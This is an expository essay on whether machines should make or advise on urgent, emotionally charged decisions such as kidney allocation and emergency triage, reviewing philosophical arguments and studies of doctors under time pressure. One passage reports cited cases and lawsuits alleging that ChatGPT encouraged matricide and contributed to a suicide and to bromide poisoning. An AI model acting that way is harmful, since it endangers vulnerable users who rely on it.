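# Objections to automated decisions under time pressure and emotional strain

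## What the objection claims and which situations it concerns

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make choices that people would otherwise make. Programs already help transplant centres work out who gets a kidney first, and others approve loans or screen job applications. One common objection concerns the circumstances of a decision more than its subject. Many people hold that nobody should rely on a machine when a choice has to be made quickly, or when the people involved are frightened, grieving or angry.

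Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, report a case that a kidney transplant surgeon described to them. Someone woke him at 3 a.m. to say that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. The odds of a successful transplant were falling as time passed, the staff needed to prepare the chosen patient, and he had to leave for the hospital. He was groggy, had no time to look at charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

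In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* (2025), an essay from New York University's Center for Bioethics, DeVita imagines a road pileup that sends more casualties to the nearest hospital than its staff can handle. The physicians must triage them, ranking them quickly for treatment to save the most lives. They weigh injuries, medications and likely diagnoses together with moral considerations such as age, draw interim conclusions, and revise them as the scene changes. DeVita grants that sometimes there is no right answer. Unlike the surgeon, who makes one choice among patients he knows, these physicians make many choices among strangers, with the injured in front of them.

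### Decisions, advice, hurry and strain

Suppose the surgeon's hospital owns a program that ranks the candidates for a kidney. The program makes an automated decision if it picks a patient and the staff start preparing that patient without any person choosing in that case. It gives automated advice if it names a patient and the surgeon then decides. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want only the advice. Their program would learn from the surgeon's answers to hundreds of hypothetical conflicts between patients, and would predict what he would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. If the prediction matches his choice, he has reason to be more confident. If it doesn't, he has reason to stop and think again, and to ask someone else if there is time. "The doctor still has to decide," they write. DeVita also distinguishes an assistant that sets out options and their risks from an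 agent that chooses, and most of his scepticism is about the agent.

Under a deadline, it gets hard to tell an automated decision from a human one. A surgeon who glances at a name and taps "accept" four seconds later has formally made a decision. British law has two tests for such a case, and they may well lead to different results. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force in February 2026, the general test for a solely automated decision is whether there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A four-second tap might not count as meaningful. The same section sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, where a decision does not count as solely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, and the surgeon's tap would easily meet that test.

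US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinician can independently review the basis of the advice. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, withholds that exemption from software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to grow with urgency. So advice given in an emergency may have much the same effect as a decision. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

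Psychologists distinguish time pressure from simply having a deadline, since an hour is ample for a choice that takes ten minutes. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, told people how much time various tasks required and how much was available, then asked how much pressure they would feel. The relative difference between the two times fitted the answers better than the plain difference or the ratio did. Some researchers also include the feeling in the definition. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, the protocol for an experiment on clinical decisions under time pressure, counts a deadline as time pressure only when it causes stress that a person feels the need to cope with.

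To compare people with machines, it is better to define time pressure as having less time than the decision-maker needs to decide well, and to leave out the feeling of being rushed. The comparison then doesn't depend on whether a program can feel rushed. This definition also makes time pressure relative to the decision-maker. Three minutes may be far too little for a surgeon with six charts to read and plenty for a program that reads them in two seconds.

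Emotional strain is fear, grief, anger or distress strong enough to affect a judgement. Nothing in the surgeon's story suggests that he was upset, so his case is mainly one of time pressure, though he was also tired. A widow with three months to decide whether to sue a hospital faces emotional strain with little time pressure. But one often causes the other. *Parents’ experiences of being involved in medical decision-making for their child*, a review of studies on children with life-limiting conditions, reports that parents often had to decide at short notice about resuscitation, cancer treatment and end-of-life care, and that the lack of time itself caused anxiety and fear.

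In those decisions the parent chooses whether the child lives or dies. Discussions of the objection tend to overlook this difference between the decider and the person whom the decision concerns. Strain can affect either or both, and handing the decision to a machine can at best remove the decider's. A terrified man on a trolley in the overwhelmed emergency room is still terrified, and whoever or whatever decides about him still has to notice this and work out, say, whether he means it when he refuses treatment. When DeVita accuses language models, the programs behind chatbots, of ethical insensitivity, he points to conversations with people in delusional and dangerous states of mind. The user was the one under strain, and the failure, if DeVita is right, was in how the machine responded, so an argument that machines keep calm does not address his criticism.

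Much of the dispute depends on the difference between hurried and considered judgements. A hurried judgement is the one a person actually makes under time pressure or emotional strain, such as the name the surgeon gives at 3 a.m. His considered judgement is the name he would give if he were informed, calm and unbiased and had enough time. It is hypothetical, and he may never make it about this kidney or any other.

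More time does not guarantee a considered judgement, either. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) distinguish fast judgements, which are easy and take roughly thirty seconds or less, from slow ones, which may involve long reasoning, research and discussion with others. A doctor's advice after a thorough examination is slow in this sense, but a slow judgement can still be ignorant or spiteful. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect better judgements from hospital ethics committees, which have far more time than the surgeon, but they note that members rarely manage to review all the information carefully, that some members get more of a hearing than others, and that groupthink is a danger. A considered judgement is also free of these faults and comes close to the verdict of what moral philosophers call an ideal observer,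 an imagined judge who is fully informed, rational and impartial.

### Three claims that pass for one

Someone who distrusts machines in emergencies may mean that the machine itself performs worse under pressure. A program that normally works through a problem at length may have to answer with a fraction of the usual computation. It may also give a worse answer to a panicked message than to the same facts stated calmly. This is a claim about behaviour, so a tester can check it by giving a program the same case with and without the pressure. If the answers are equally good, the claim is false of that program, at least for similar cases.

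Or they may mean that the machine lacks something that such situations demand. DeVita argues that people acquire moral competence by living among other people, which gives them empathy and what he calls relational moral knowledge, a practised grasp of how to treat others as circumstances change. He concludes that a machine cannot have this knowledge because it cannot have the experience. He adds that the facts and moral demands of an overwhelmed emergency room interact and shift in ways that nobody can easily put into text, numbers or data structures. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are far more hopeful about machines, but they recognise the worry. They observe that many people react with horror to the idea of a machine deciding who gets a kidney but do not object in the same way to a machine that diagnoses disease. One explanation they consider is that a machine cannot know what it is like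 to be a patient fighting to stay alive.

This complaint is not specific to decisions under pressure, since a machine that lacks empathy lacks it at all times. DeVita's own examples of high-stakes decisions include marriage and mortgages, which most people take their time over. The complaint becomes an objection about emergencies only if one adds that emergencies call for more of the missing quality than other decisions do, or that they leave no time for a person to supply it. Either addition might be true, but each needs its own argument.

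The remaining claim is that many programs learn from human judgements that may have been made in a hurry. Evans and colleagues explain that this is likely because slow judgements cost too much to collect in bulk. If it takes five hours of fact-checking to find the mistakes in a video lecture, nobody will pay for millions of such checks, whereas clicks and "likes" cost next to nothing. A program that recommends lectures based on clicks will then favour those that look good at a glance. Sometimes this does no harm, since a glance is enough to reject an off-topic lecture, but viewers will not notice plausible errors that way.

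The same worry applies to language models, because developers adjust them using people's comparisons or ratings of their answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, taking a little under a minute per judgement on average. Talking through their reasons afterwards took about another five minutes per item. A minute may be enough for many such comparisons, but *DxHF* (2025) reports that comparing long passages is hard work, that some crowdworkers are careful while others rush, and that unreliable feedback can lead to biased models.

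Emergency medicine has a version of the objection that is closer to DeVita's case. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* presents a model, built on the records of 133,198 patients, that predicts the urgency level a patient would receive on the Korean triage scale. Most earlier models predicted later outcomes, such as admission or death, whereas this one reproduces the triage decision itself. According to the paper, the nurses who make these decisions are prone to fatigue, bias and the effects of crowding. A model like this could run identically at noon and at 3 a.m. and still reproduce the hurried judgements it learned from.

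How to answer the objection depends on which claim it makes. More computing power, or tests with panicky messages, might solve the problem if a machine gets worse under pressure. They would not help a machine that learned from rushed answers, which needs better answers to learn from. If DeVita is right about empathy and relational knowledge, none of these remedies would address his objection.

### Unreliable compared with whom?

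Suppose the surgeon's program picks the wrong patient one time in ten. Whether that makes it unreliable depends on how often he would pick the wrong one himself, half awake and without the charts. A machine is unreliable for a decision only relative to whoever or whatever would otherwise make it in the time available. For the kidney, that might be the surgeon, a colleague on call, a fixed rule such as giving it to the patient who has waited longest, or a coin flip, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg include as an option for participants in their study. It cannot be an ethics committee that will not meet before the kidney spoils, or the surgeon after a good night's sleep. Waiting for either is also a choice, and the patients suffer the consequences.

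A fair comparison must give the machine and the human the same amount of time and the same patients. A critic may instead compare the machine with a wise physician who has plenty of time, while an enthusiast may compare a machine that has handled only tidy test cases with a nurse at the end of a double shift. The comparison must also look beyond average performance, because Evans and colleagues warn that programs for predicting slow judgements may do reasonably well on most cases and still make large errors on the demanding ones.

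It is also hard to say what counts as the wrong patient. Later tests often settle whether a diagnosis was right, but no test will settle which of two patients with equal medical claims should get a kidney. In the preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, participants broadly agreed that urgency should affect who gets a kidney and that race and wealth should not, but they disagreed about criminal records and the number of a patient's dependants. One possible standard for both the surgeon and the program is the surgeon's own considered judgement. By that standard, the surgeon at 3 a.m. can be unreliable too, and a program might in principle come closer than he does to what he would say on reflection.

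This possibility makes the opposite claim appealing. On this view, hurried and distressing decisions are exactly the ones to give to machines, because machines do not tire or panic. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that AI "will not be misled by intense emotions", and that it will not forget information or get confused by its complexity. *Using natural language processing in facilitating pre-hospital telephone triage of emergency calls* reports a similar view from American research in emergency departments. According to that research, time constraints, distress, fatigue or hunger can sway a triage nurse, and machine learning removes these factors because it works independently of the nurses. Even DeVita, who goes on to raise doubts, accepts that a program that lays out the options could save time in an emergency room or a military operation.

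The opposite claim directly addresses only one of the three claims, that machines get worse under pressure, and even there it assumes that something without fatigue or fear has no other way of doing worse. It does not address DeVita's complaint about empathy. A program's independence from the nurses on duty tonight also helps little if it learned triage from the decisions of equally tired nurses last year. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognize this problem. They claim these advantages only for computers that are "properly programmed", and much of their article is about how to correct for the ignorance, confusion and bias in the human judgements from which such a program would learn.

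## The case that machines cannot be trusted in such situations

DeVita's complaint about empathy belongs to a longer argument that nobody should trust machines with urgent, high-stakes decisions. He made it in December 2025, in a manuscript on his own website that has not gone through peer review. He doesn't number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Urgent, high-stakes decisions combine facts with moral considerations, and both change as events unfold.
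2. Judging them well takes empathy, moral perception (noticing what matters morally in a scene) and a readiness to depart from rules.
3. People acquire these abilities through social and bodily experience.
4. Machines do not have that experience.
5. So the decisions that machines make in such situations are unreliable.

The last statement does not strictly follow from the others. A pocket calculator gets sums right without ever having learned to count on its fingers, and a machine without human experience might likewise reach good decisions in its own way. To rule this out, DeVita needs to show that no other way leads to decisions as good as people's, and most of the dispute is about whether he can. He builds on published work by several philosophers, some of whom are more hopeful about machines than he is. One of them, Peter Railton, raises several of the best objections to his argument.

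### Facts, moral considerations and skill

In medicine, the facts DeVita has in mind include a patient's diagnosis, prognosis, test results and blood type, while the moral considerations concern how one treats people and what one owes them. In the overfull emergency room, the two keep affecting each other. If a second surgeon arrives, the staff may be able to save a casualty they had given up on, and they now owe him an operation. This description is hard to fault, but there is more reason to doubt DeVita's inference that the mixture is "too complex to compute" because nobody can easily formalise it.

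Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give him some support. The two legal scholars, who write about decisions such as hiring, sentencing and university admissions, argue that handing such a decision to a machine changes the decision itself. Machines are good with quantities, so factors that are easy to count tend to displace those that aren't. An admissions office could be perfectly consistent by looking only at grades and test scores, but it also wants a varied class and an occasional exception for an unusual applicant. In triage, a machine can easily use a casualty's pulse but may overlook that only he can tell the staff how many children were in the car, which may matter a great deal in the next five minutes.

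But a machine may be able to learn what people cannot write down as rules. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares ethics with language. An innate grammar once seemed the only explanation for how children learn to speak, because what they hear seemed too limited to learn from. Programs have since learned much of the structure of language from large bodies of text, using general learning methods and no built-in grammar. Railton asks whether programs could learn the ethically relevant structure of situations from human interaction in a similar way.

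Progress in language models also weakens the point about quantities. One of Solove and Matsumi's examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Unlike that kind of program, a language model can read a nurse's free-text notes. But someone still has to write the notes, and perhaps nobody will have done so in the first minutes after a pileup.

*Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) defends in detail the claim that good judgement departs from rules. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows a rule that requires no experience, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has learned what a straining engine sounds like, which no definition could have taught him, and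 changes gear when he hears it. A competent driver has too much to attend to, so he picks a plan, considers only what bears on it, and feels relief or dismay at the result. A proficient driver senses at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast but still has to work out what to do, whereas an expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without deliberation.

The brothers think that ethics may develop in the same way. A child learns never to lie, so she tells a killer where her friend is hiding. Horrified at the result, she adopts a maxim that allows for exceptions. With enough experience, she would know when to lie without consulting any maxim.

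If this is right, time pressure need not hurt an expert much. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that excellent chess players can move in five to ten seconds without playing seriously worse. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own in a series of games. He is only one player, but his results suggest how a physician with twenty years in emergency medicine might judge well in a moment.

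The brothers' claims about ethics are conditional, however, and they accept that people can trust such intuitions only in familiar situations. An expert who meets something unfamiliar goes back to reasoning. In DeVita's own example, a pileup overwhelms the hospital. The physician on duty may never have seen one like it, and so may have little relevant expertise.

A machine can also play chess without a beginner's rules of thumb. Railton lists game playing among the skills that programs have learned without anyone programming in policies for them, and the best chess programs now beat every human player. Dreyfus can reply that ethics, unlike chess, has no winner. In *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), he says that only an ethical expert can recognise another. He describes videos of beginners, competent paramedics and experts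 performing CPR. Competent viewers mistook the competent performers for the experts because those performers followed the rules, and only expert viewers identified the experts correctly.

That reply makes it harder to call a machine unreliable. If expert opinion is the only test of ethical skill, a critic has to show the machine's decisions to experts, and a fair test would hide which decisions came from a machine. The experts might approve of the machine's decisions.

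Aristotle called this kind of expertise phronēsis, or practical wisdom, and Groff and Symons (2023) propose it as a test of how far the moral capacities of machines could go. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor divides it into faculties including moral perception, fitting emotion, imagination and sound deliberation, and writes that artificial agents possess none of them. She also writes that phronēsis is rare among human beings, if Aristotle is right. The alternative to the machine is whichever physician is on duty that night, who may lack phronēsis too.

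### Emotion as distortion and as information

Whether a machine needs empathy depends partly on how feelings affect judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count freedom from intense emotion among a machine's advantages. Solove and Matsumi think that emotion can improve decisions about people as well as spoil them. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable or important.

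A physician in the overfull emergency room hears that a motorcyclist caused the pileup by racing. A child has just died in front of her. Two casualties now need the one free operating theatre, and the man in the worse condition is wearing motorcycle leathers. She sends the other one in. She had reason to be angry about the crash, but she blamed this man because of his clothes, when he had only stopped to help. Even if he had been the one racing, her task was to save the most lives, and his guilt would not have made his injuries less urgent.

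She may never notice her mistake, because she will probably think of a medical reason for preferring the other patient. DeVita himself says that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards. Imagining the same man in a suit could expose the error. If she would then have sent him in first, her anger distorted her judgement.

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward is looking after a patient who came back from an operation three hours ago. Every reading on his chart is normal, but he answers a little late, he has stopped grumbling about the food, and his colour looks wrong to her, though she couldn't say how. She feels alarmed and calls the surgeon, who finds internal bleeding before the patient's blood pressure drops. None of these signs would have justified a call by itself. Her alarm combined them, drew her attention away from her other patients and made her call. This is close to Railton's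 description of affect as a capacity to bring together many streams of information and evaluation, and to redirect attention, memory, inference and motivation towards a challenge.

The nurse's alarm was a response to signs relevant to whether a patient is bleeding, while the physician's anger was a response to clothes. Yet the two women may have felt equally sure. Railton observes that intuitive assessments typically feel compelling even when people have little idea how they reached them. With an hour to spare, the physician could have asked a colleague to look at both men. Under time pressure, she could only act on the feeling or set it aside. The nurse's story also leaves out the nights when she felt the same alarm and nothing was wrong, and without counting those, nobody can tell how reliable her alarm is.

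A program doesn't get angry at a patient for wearing a motorcyclist's jacket, but if it learned from the records of angry physicians who put motorcyclists last, it may put them last too. A program that reads only the chart would also miss bleeding whose signs aren't recorded there. A camera and the records of many earlier patients might give it the missing information without it needing to feel alarm.

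Dreyfus would probably object that this ignores how the nurse learned to notice such things. In the interview with Shields and colleagues, he says that people need feelings to become skilled. He argues that someone who enjoys skidding round bends never becomes a good driver, and someone who feels no regret after doing wrong never becomes a moral person. He draws on Patricia Benner, who applied the skill model to nursing. Nurses who let themselves get involved feel good when they have helped a patient die with dignity and bad when they have handled it wrongly, and they can become experts. Others find their failures too painful to face, treat the work as a business, never get beyond competence and burn out.

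If Benner's account is accurate, a hospital that teaches its staff to keep their feelings out of their work may end up with worse nurses. But what people learn from regret depends on those around them. Dreyfus says that regrets must be appropriate for one's culture, and in a hospital where everyone puts motorcyclists last, the physician would have nothing to regret. A learning program can learn from mistakes without feeling regret, because it adjusts when someone marks its answer wrong. This may not fully replace regret, since a nurse can regret a decision that nobody else ever questioned.

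Philosophers and psychologists have a similar dispute about moral intuitions. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, contrasts the idea that feelings are automatic, "button-pushing" responses with neuroscience research suggesting that the affective system learns flexibly. Greene (2017), a psychologist, questions whether this warrants much optimism, because decades of research have found that intuitive judgements are often unreliable and draw inflexibly on limited information.

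The usual test cases involve a runaway trolley. Most people would divert it from five workers onto a track where it kills one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic aversion to killing with one's own muscles. Railton tried two variants on his students. In one, you can save the five by beckoning to a man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Although this involves no pushing, 60 to 70 per cent of the students said not to beckon. In the other, you wave the five off the track, and a sixth worker who sees you wave steps onto it and dies. In this case, 70 to 90 per cent said to wave.

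Railton also asked the students how far they would trust a roommate who had done these things. Most students would lose trust in a roommate who had pushed or beckoned, while diverting the trolley or waving would mostly make no difference. He infers that the intuitions reflect what kind of person would act that way. He collected these answers by keypad during lectures and calls them only suggestive. If he is right, the feelings carry information about someone's character, which may be little help in deciding which of two casualties to treat first.

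Some of this case may not apply to machines. Railton asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve to spare five pedestrians if this meant hitting a wall and killing its occupant. Over several years, approval rose from 35 to 65 per cent. He suggests that students may have stopped thinking of the car as a person with a character and begun to think about general rules. A triage program may not need every feeling that helps people to judge one another.

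### Must a machine have lived among people?

The research on children that Railton reviews fits DeVita's view of how people become morally competent. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do from how they behave. In their second year, they will help a stranger finish a task that has gone wrong, without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Children learn much of this before adults explicitly teach it.

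But people's way of acquiring an ability need not be the only way. Railton thinks that infants start with curiosity, a readiness to trust others until they have reason not to, and a strong ability to learn by predicting, and he sees no reason why a machine could not start with the same. It could watch many hours of human behaviour, try to predict what comes next, and work alongside people as an apprentice. He admits that he has no expertise in building such a machine.

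*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) recommends that machines learn virtue as Aristotle thought people do, by experience and by imitating people of good character. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Cruz agrees with DeVita that having a body matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a fully general intelligence would need a body, and that having one would lead it to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination and sociality.

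If a machine learns by imitating people, someone must choose whom it imitates, which is difficult if only experts can recognise experts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton says that people have no single value system to give a machine. He suggests that the aim could be to let it learn the most justified one.

DeVita would reply that watching is not enough. He uses "relational moral knowledge" to mean experiences and the dispositions they leave behind, and he compares it to a person's sense of how her view will change as she moves. Descriptions of other people's movements would hardly give her that sense. But many people are good at helping with things they have never been through. For example, a midwife who has never given birth can tell when a labour is going badly. She has at least felt pain and fear, though, so her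 case does not settle whether a machine that has felt nothing could do as well.

Railton thinks a machine could, in principle, be sensitive to ethical concerns, which he defines as being reliably able to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. To simulate another person's state of mind, it would need to model that state well from behaviour and give the person's goals weight for their own sake, but it would not need to relive the experience. Similarly, he argues, a program could translate the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", rather than the clumsier "snows of previous years", without feeling nostalgia. He also points out that governments, universities and trade unions keep agreements and hold themselves to norms, although they have no feelings. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because these institutions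 consist of people who have feelings.

Railton thinks ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop together. Psychopaths seem to count against this, since they can be articulate yet indifferent to others. But he cites research that they have serious deficits in attention and impulse control, and that they foresee bad outcomes poorly, even for themselves, which he takes as a sign that the two abilities are linked. A sceptic could take the same research as a warning about any agent that talks well and feels nothing. However, an impairment in a human brain is weak evidence about a program that never had the affected parts.

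DeVita uses Railton's definition of affect to argue that language models don't have any. The definition suits this argument poorly because it describes what affect does and doesn't mention how it feels. Railton even suggests that designers may wish to copy those functions. Under this definition, we would judge whether a machine has affect by its behavior, and its lack of a childhood or a body does not settle the question.

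DeVita also relies on Wallach and Vallor (2020). *Moral machines* argues that nobody can be assured that human-level or superintelligent systems are safe unless those systems embody something like virtue. In remarks published by the Carnegie Council, Wallach lists what people bring to moral decisions besides reasoning, including emotion, empathy and being embodied in a world with others. But Wallach and Vallor treat virtue as the right long-term goal for research on machines, which suggests that they don't rule out machines having it, though people do sometimes pursue ideals they don't expect to reach. Their work gives stronger support to the claim that present machines lack something important than to DeVita's doubt that any machine could ever acquire it.

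### From what machines lack to how well they decide

Even if machines lack empathy and everything that goes with it, DeVita still has to show that they decide badly. Since reliability is comparative, a program that ranked casualties as well as the best triage nurse would be as reliable as she is, whatever went on inside it.

DeVita objects that in medicine the reasoning behind a conclusion matters too. He cites a finding that the language model GPT-4 frequently gave flawed clinical reasons for correct answers. This is worrying because a model that is right for a bad reason may be wrong next time. Suppose a triage program has learned that patients who arrive by helicopter are badly hurt. It will do well until a storm grounds the helicopters and every casualty comes by road. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is now given. A program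 that based its decisions on the injuries themselves would cope better with the change.

Understanding matters here because it makes success in new cases more likely, but one can also test for that success directly by giving the program unfamiliar cases. People would also struggle to meet a demand for good explanations. The experts Dreyfus and Dreyfus admire act without reasoning from principles, and DeVita himself says there is no consensus on how human beings make decisions. The nurse who saved her patient because his colour looked wrong would fail a requirement to explain her decision.

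DeVita's direct evidence of bad decisions comes from conversations with chatbots. He cites a medical report of someone who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT, and two lawsuits against its developer, OpenAI, over a suicide and a killing. The plaintiffs in the second allege that ChatGPT made a user paranoid and encouraged matricide. DeVita grants that such cases are rare, but he concludes from them that artificial agents cannot respond to ethically relevant features when the stakes are high.

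That conclusion goes too far. Doctors sometimes fail to notice that a patient is suicidal, and nobody concludes that doctors are incapable of noticing. To compare chatbots with people, we would need to know how many similar conversations went well and what would have happened to the same users without a chatbot. DeVita argues more persuasively that we would not trust a person who had shown such disregard for life even once. A flaw in a widely used program can also recur in many conversations, whereas a callous doctor harms only her own patients. Both points are reasons to demand much stronger evidence of safety from a chatbot than from a single doctor.

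Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the reasoning that people decide so badly that machines must do better. They object that human and machine decisions about people differ in kind. They argue in part that many such decisions have no correct answer. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the proper length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for. A program can try to predict whether he will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that risk should count. They add that programs apply a bias consistently to everyone, while people's inconsistency limits the harm and may reflect real disagreement in a society about what matters.

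These are strong reasons against judging a machine by accuracy alone. They don't show that its decisions are worse, and Solove and Matsumi accept that machine decisions can be better or worse depending on the circumstances and goals. The reasons also have little to do with time pressure, since admissions offices and sentencing judges usually have more than a few minutes. Solove and Matsumi say we want high accuracy for landing a plane. Triage is partly like that, because we can count afterwards how many of the injured survived.

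Survival odds alone don't settle whether a child should get priority over an adult with slightly better odds. Someone has to decide how much age matters. If a program ranks the patients, the hospital can decide this beforehand, without time pressure and after hearing from people who disagree, whereas a physician without such guidance has to decide with the child in front of her. DeVita doubts that anyone could work out in advance which considerations will matter, and he may well be right about a disaster unlike any the hospital has planned for.

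## How hurry and strong emotion affect human judgement

The standard a machine needs to meet in an emergency depends on how well people would decide without it. Researchers have tested doctors and thousands of volunteers under time pressure or stress. Hurry makes judgement worse on average, but the harm ranges from large to undetectable and depends heavily on the task and the person.

### Trading accuracy for speed

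People can usually answer sooner if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and a model that Roger Ratcliff introduced in the 1970s explains how it could arise. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether a man's chest pain comes from his heart. Each sign she notices, such as his age or his grey skin, raises a running total if it points to his heart and lowers it if it points elsewhere, though some signs are misleading. She decides that it is his heart if the total reaches an upper threshold first, and that it isn't if the total reaches a lower one first.

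If the thresholds are far apart, a few misleading signs are unlikely to push the total past the wrong one, but she takes longer to decide. Under a deadline, she moves them closer together and decides sooner, but two misleading signs at the start may then be enough for her to send the man home.

Let *a* be the distance from her starting point to either threshold, *v* the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and *s* the size of its random ups and downs. The probability that she decides correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)), and her average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²). In the table, *s* is 1 and hurry is assumed to halve *a* from 1 to 0.5.

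| How clearly the signs point to the answer | Correct without hurry | Correct in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all (v = 0.1) | 55% | 52% |
| Moderately (v = 1) | 88% | 73% |
| Very clearly (v = 4) | over 99.9% | 98% |

When the signs are moderately clear, hurry cuts her average decision time by about 70 per cent and her accuracy by 15 percentage points. Her accuracy falls far less when the signs are very clear, because a little evidence is enough, or when they are obscure, because more evidence hardly helps. If *v* is zero, she will be right half the time however long she thinks. If she has learned to read the signs the wrong way round, *v* is negative, and more time makes her more likely to be wrong.

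Researchers mostly use this model for choices between two options that take about a second, so it is only a rough guide to a diagnosis that takes minutes. Like some rival models, it assumes that hurried and unhurried people go through much the same process. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested that idea with a different model, in which people weigh all the information at once until it settles in favour of one option. They had 128 people choose between pairs of stocks, using the predictions of four experts whose past accuracy was on the screen. They told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. Those who reflected came closer to the statistically best choices, but the same model fitted most people best in both groups. The study found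 no sign that reflection made people switch to step-by-step rules. However, nobody faced a strict deadline, and a severe one might still force people to use cruder methods.

### Doctors against the clock

In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) had 42 residents, doctors training as specialists, diagnose eight written cases at hospitals in Saudi Arabia. After each case, a computer told 23 of them that they were behind schedule, whatever their actual pace. These residents averaged 96 seconds per case, compared with 152 seconds for the other 19. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers, the hurried residents scored 0.33 and the others 0.51, which amounts to about 37 per cent more errors. Time pressure accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.15), a large effect by the standards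 of psychology, but the groups were small and its true size is uncertain.

Several of the same researchers also report a null result. In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) gave 37 residents four straightforward cases and four complex ones. According to Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, the residents under time pressure averaged 0.80 on the straightforward cases and 0.25 on the complex ones, compared with 0.81 and 0.26 for the others. But the only sign that they were running late was a pair of coloured bars, and they worked only 12 seconds faster per case, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of hurry.

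Two other null results are harder to dismiss, because the doctors did speed up. Alqahtani describes a 2014 experiment in which Norman and colleagues asked some residents to diagnose 20 cases quickly and others to be slow and careful. The quick group took about 30 per cent less time, and both groups got about 45 per cent of the cases right. Monteiro and colleagues then found the same with both experienced emergency physicians and less experienced doctors. They tested 46 experienced physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, according to the review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*

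One possible explanation is that these doctors felt less pressure. Norman's instructions to the quick group stressed accuracy twice, whereas the instructions in the experiment that found harm stressed speed six times and mentioned accuracy once. Alqahtani also suggests that hurry only harms doctors of intermediate experience with cases of intermediate difficulty, because extra time doesn't help a doctor who lacks the knowledge for a very hard case, and a sufficiently experienced doctor doesn't need it. Similarly, the nurse in the model loses most when the signs are moderately clear.

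The evidence for this window is thin. When Alqahtani looked only at the four hardest of the eight cases, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). This does not show that the difference had vanished, because four cases measure a doctor's skill less precisely than eight. Among the more experienced half of the residents, time pressure had no visible effect (p = 0.65), but that comparison included only about twenty people. Alqahtani chose both analyses after seeing the main result, so their results are better treated as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

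Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, tested a more experienced group, 39 emergency physicians of whom most had finished their training. The physicians read a description of a patient with signs of a blood clot in the lung, then listed their three most likely diagnoses. Some had only 62 seconds to read it, with a countdown on the screen. Time pressure had no significant effect on whether they listed the clot (p = 0.09). Among the 32 who listed it, those under time pressure were more likely to put it first, but the estimate is so imprecise that the odds could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 121 times as high. Physicians were clearly more likely to think of a clot when the description opened with textbook phrases such as "hemoptysis" than when it scattered the same facts in plainer words.

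If hurry does harm diagnosis, part of the reason may be that doctors think of fewer possible conditions, and so don't look for the ones they miss. Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018), in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, found that doctors under time pressure reported more stress (5.80 against 4.69) and came up with fewer plausible alternative diagnoses (0.37 against 0.51). They conclude that both contribute to the loss of accuracy.

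Hurry also leaves less time to look things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions, first from memory and then with a tool for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36 to 65 per cent under low time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 per cent under high time pressure.

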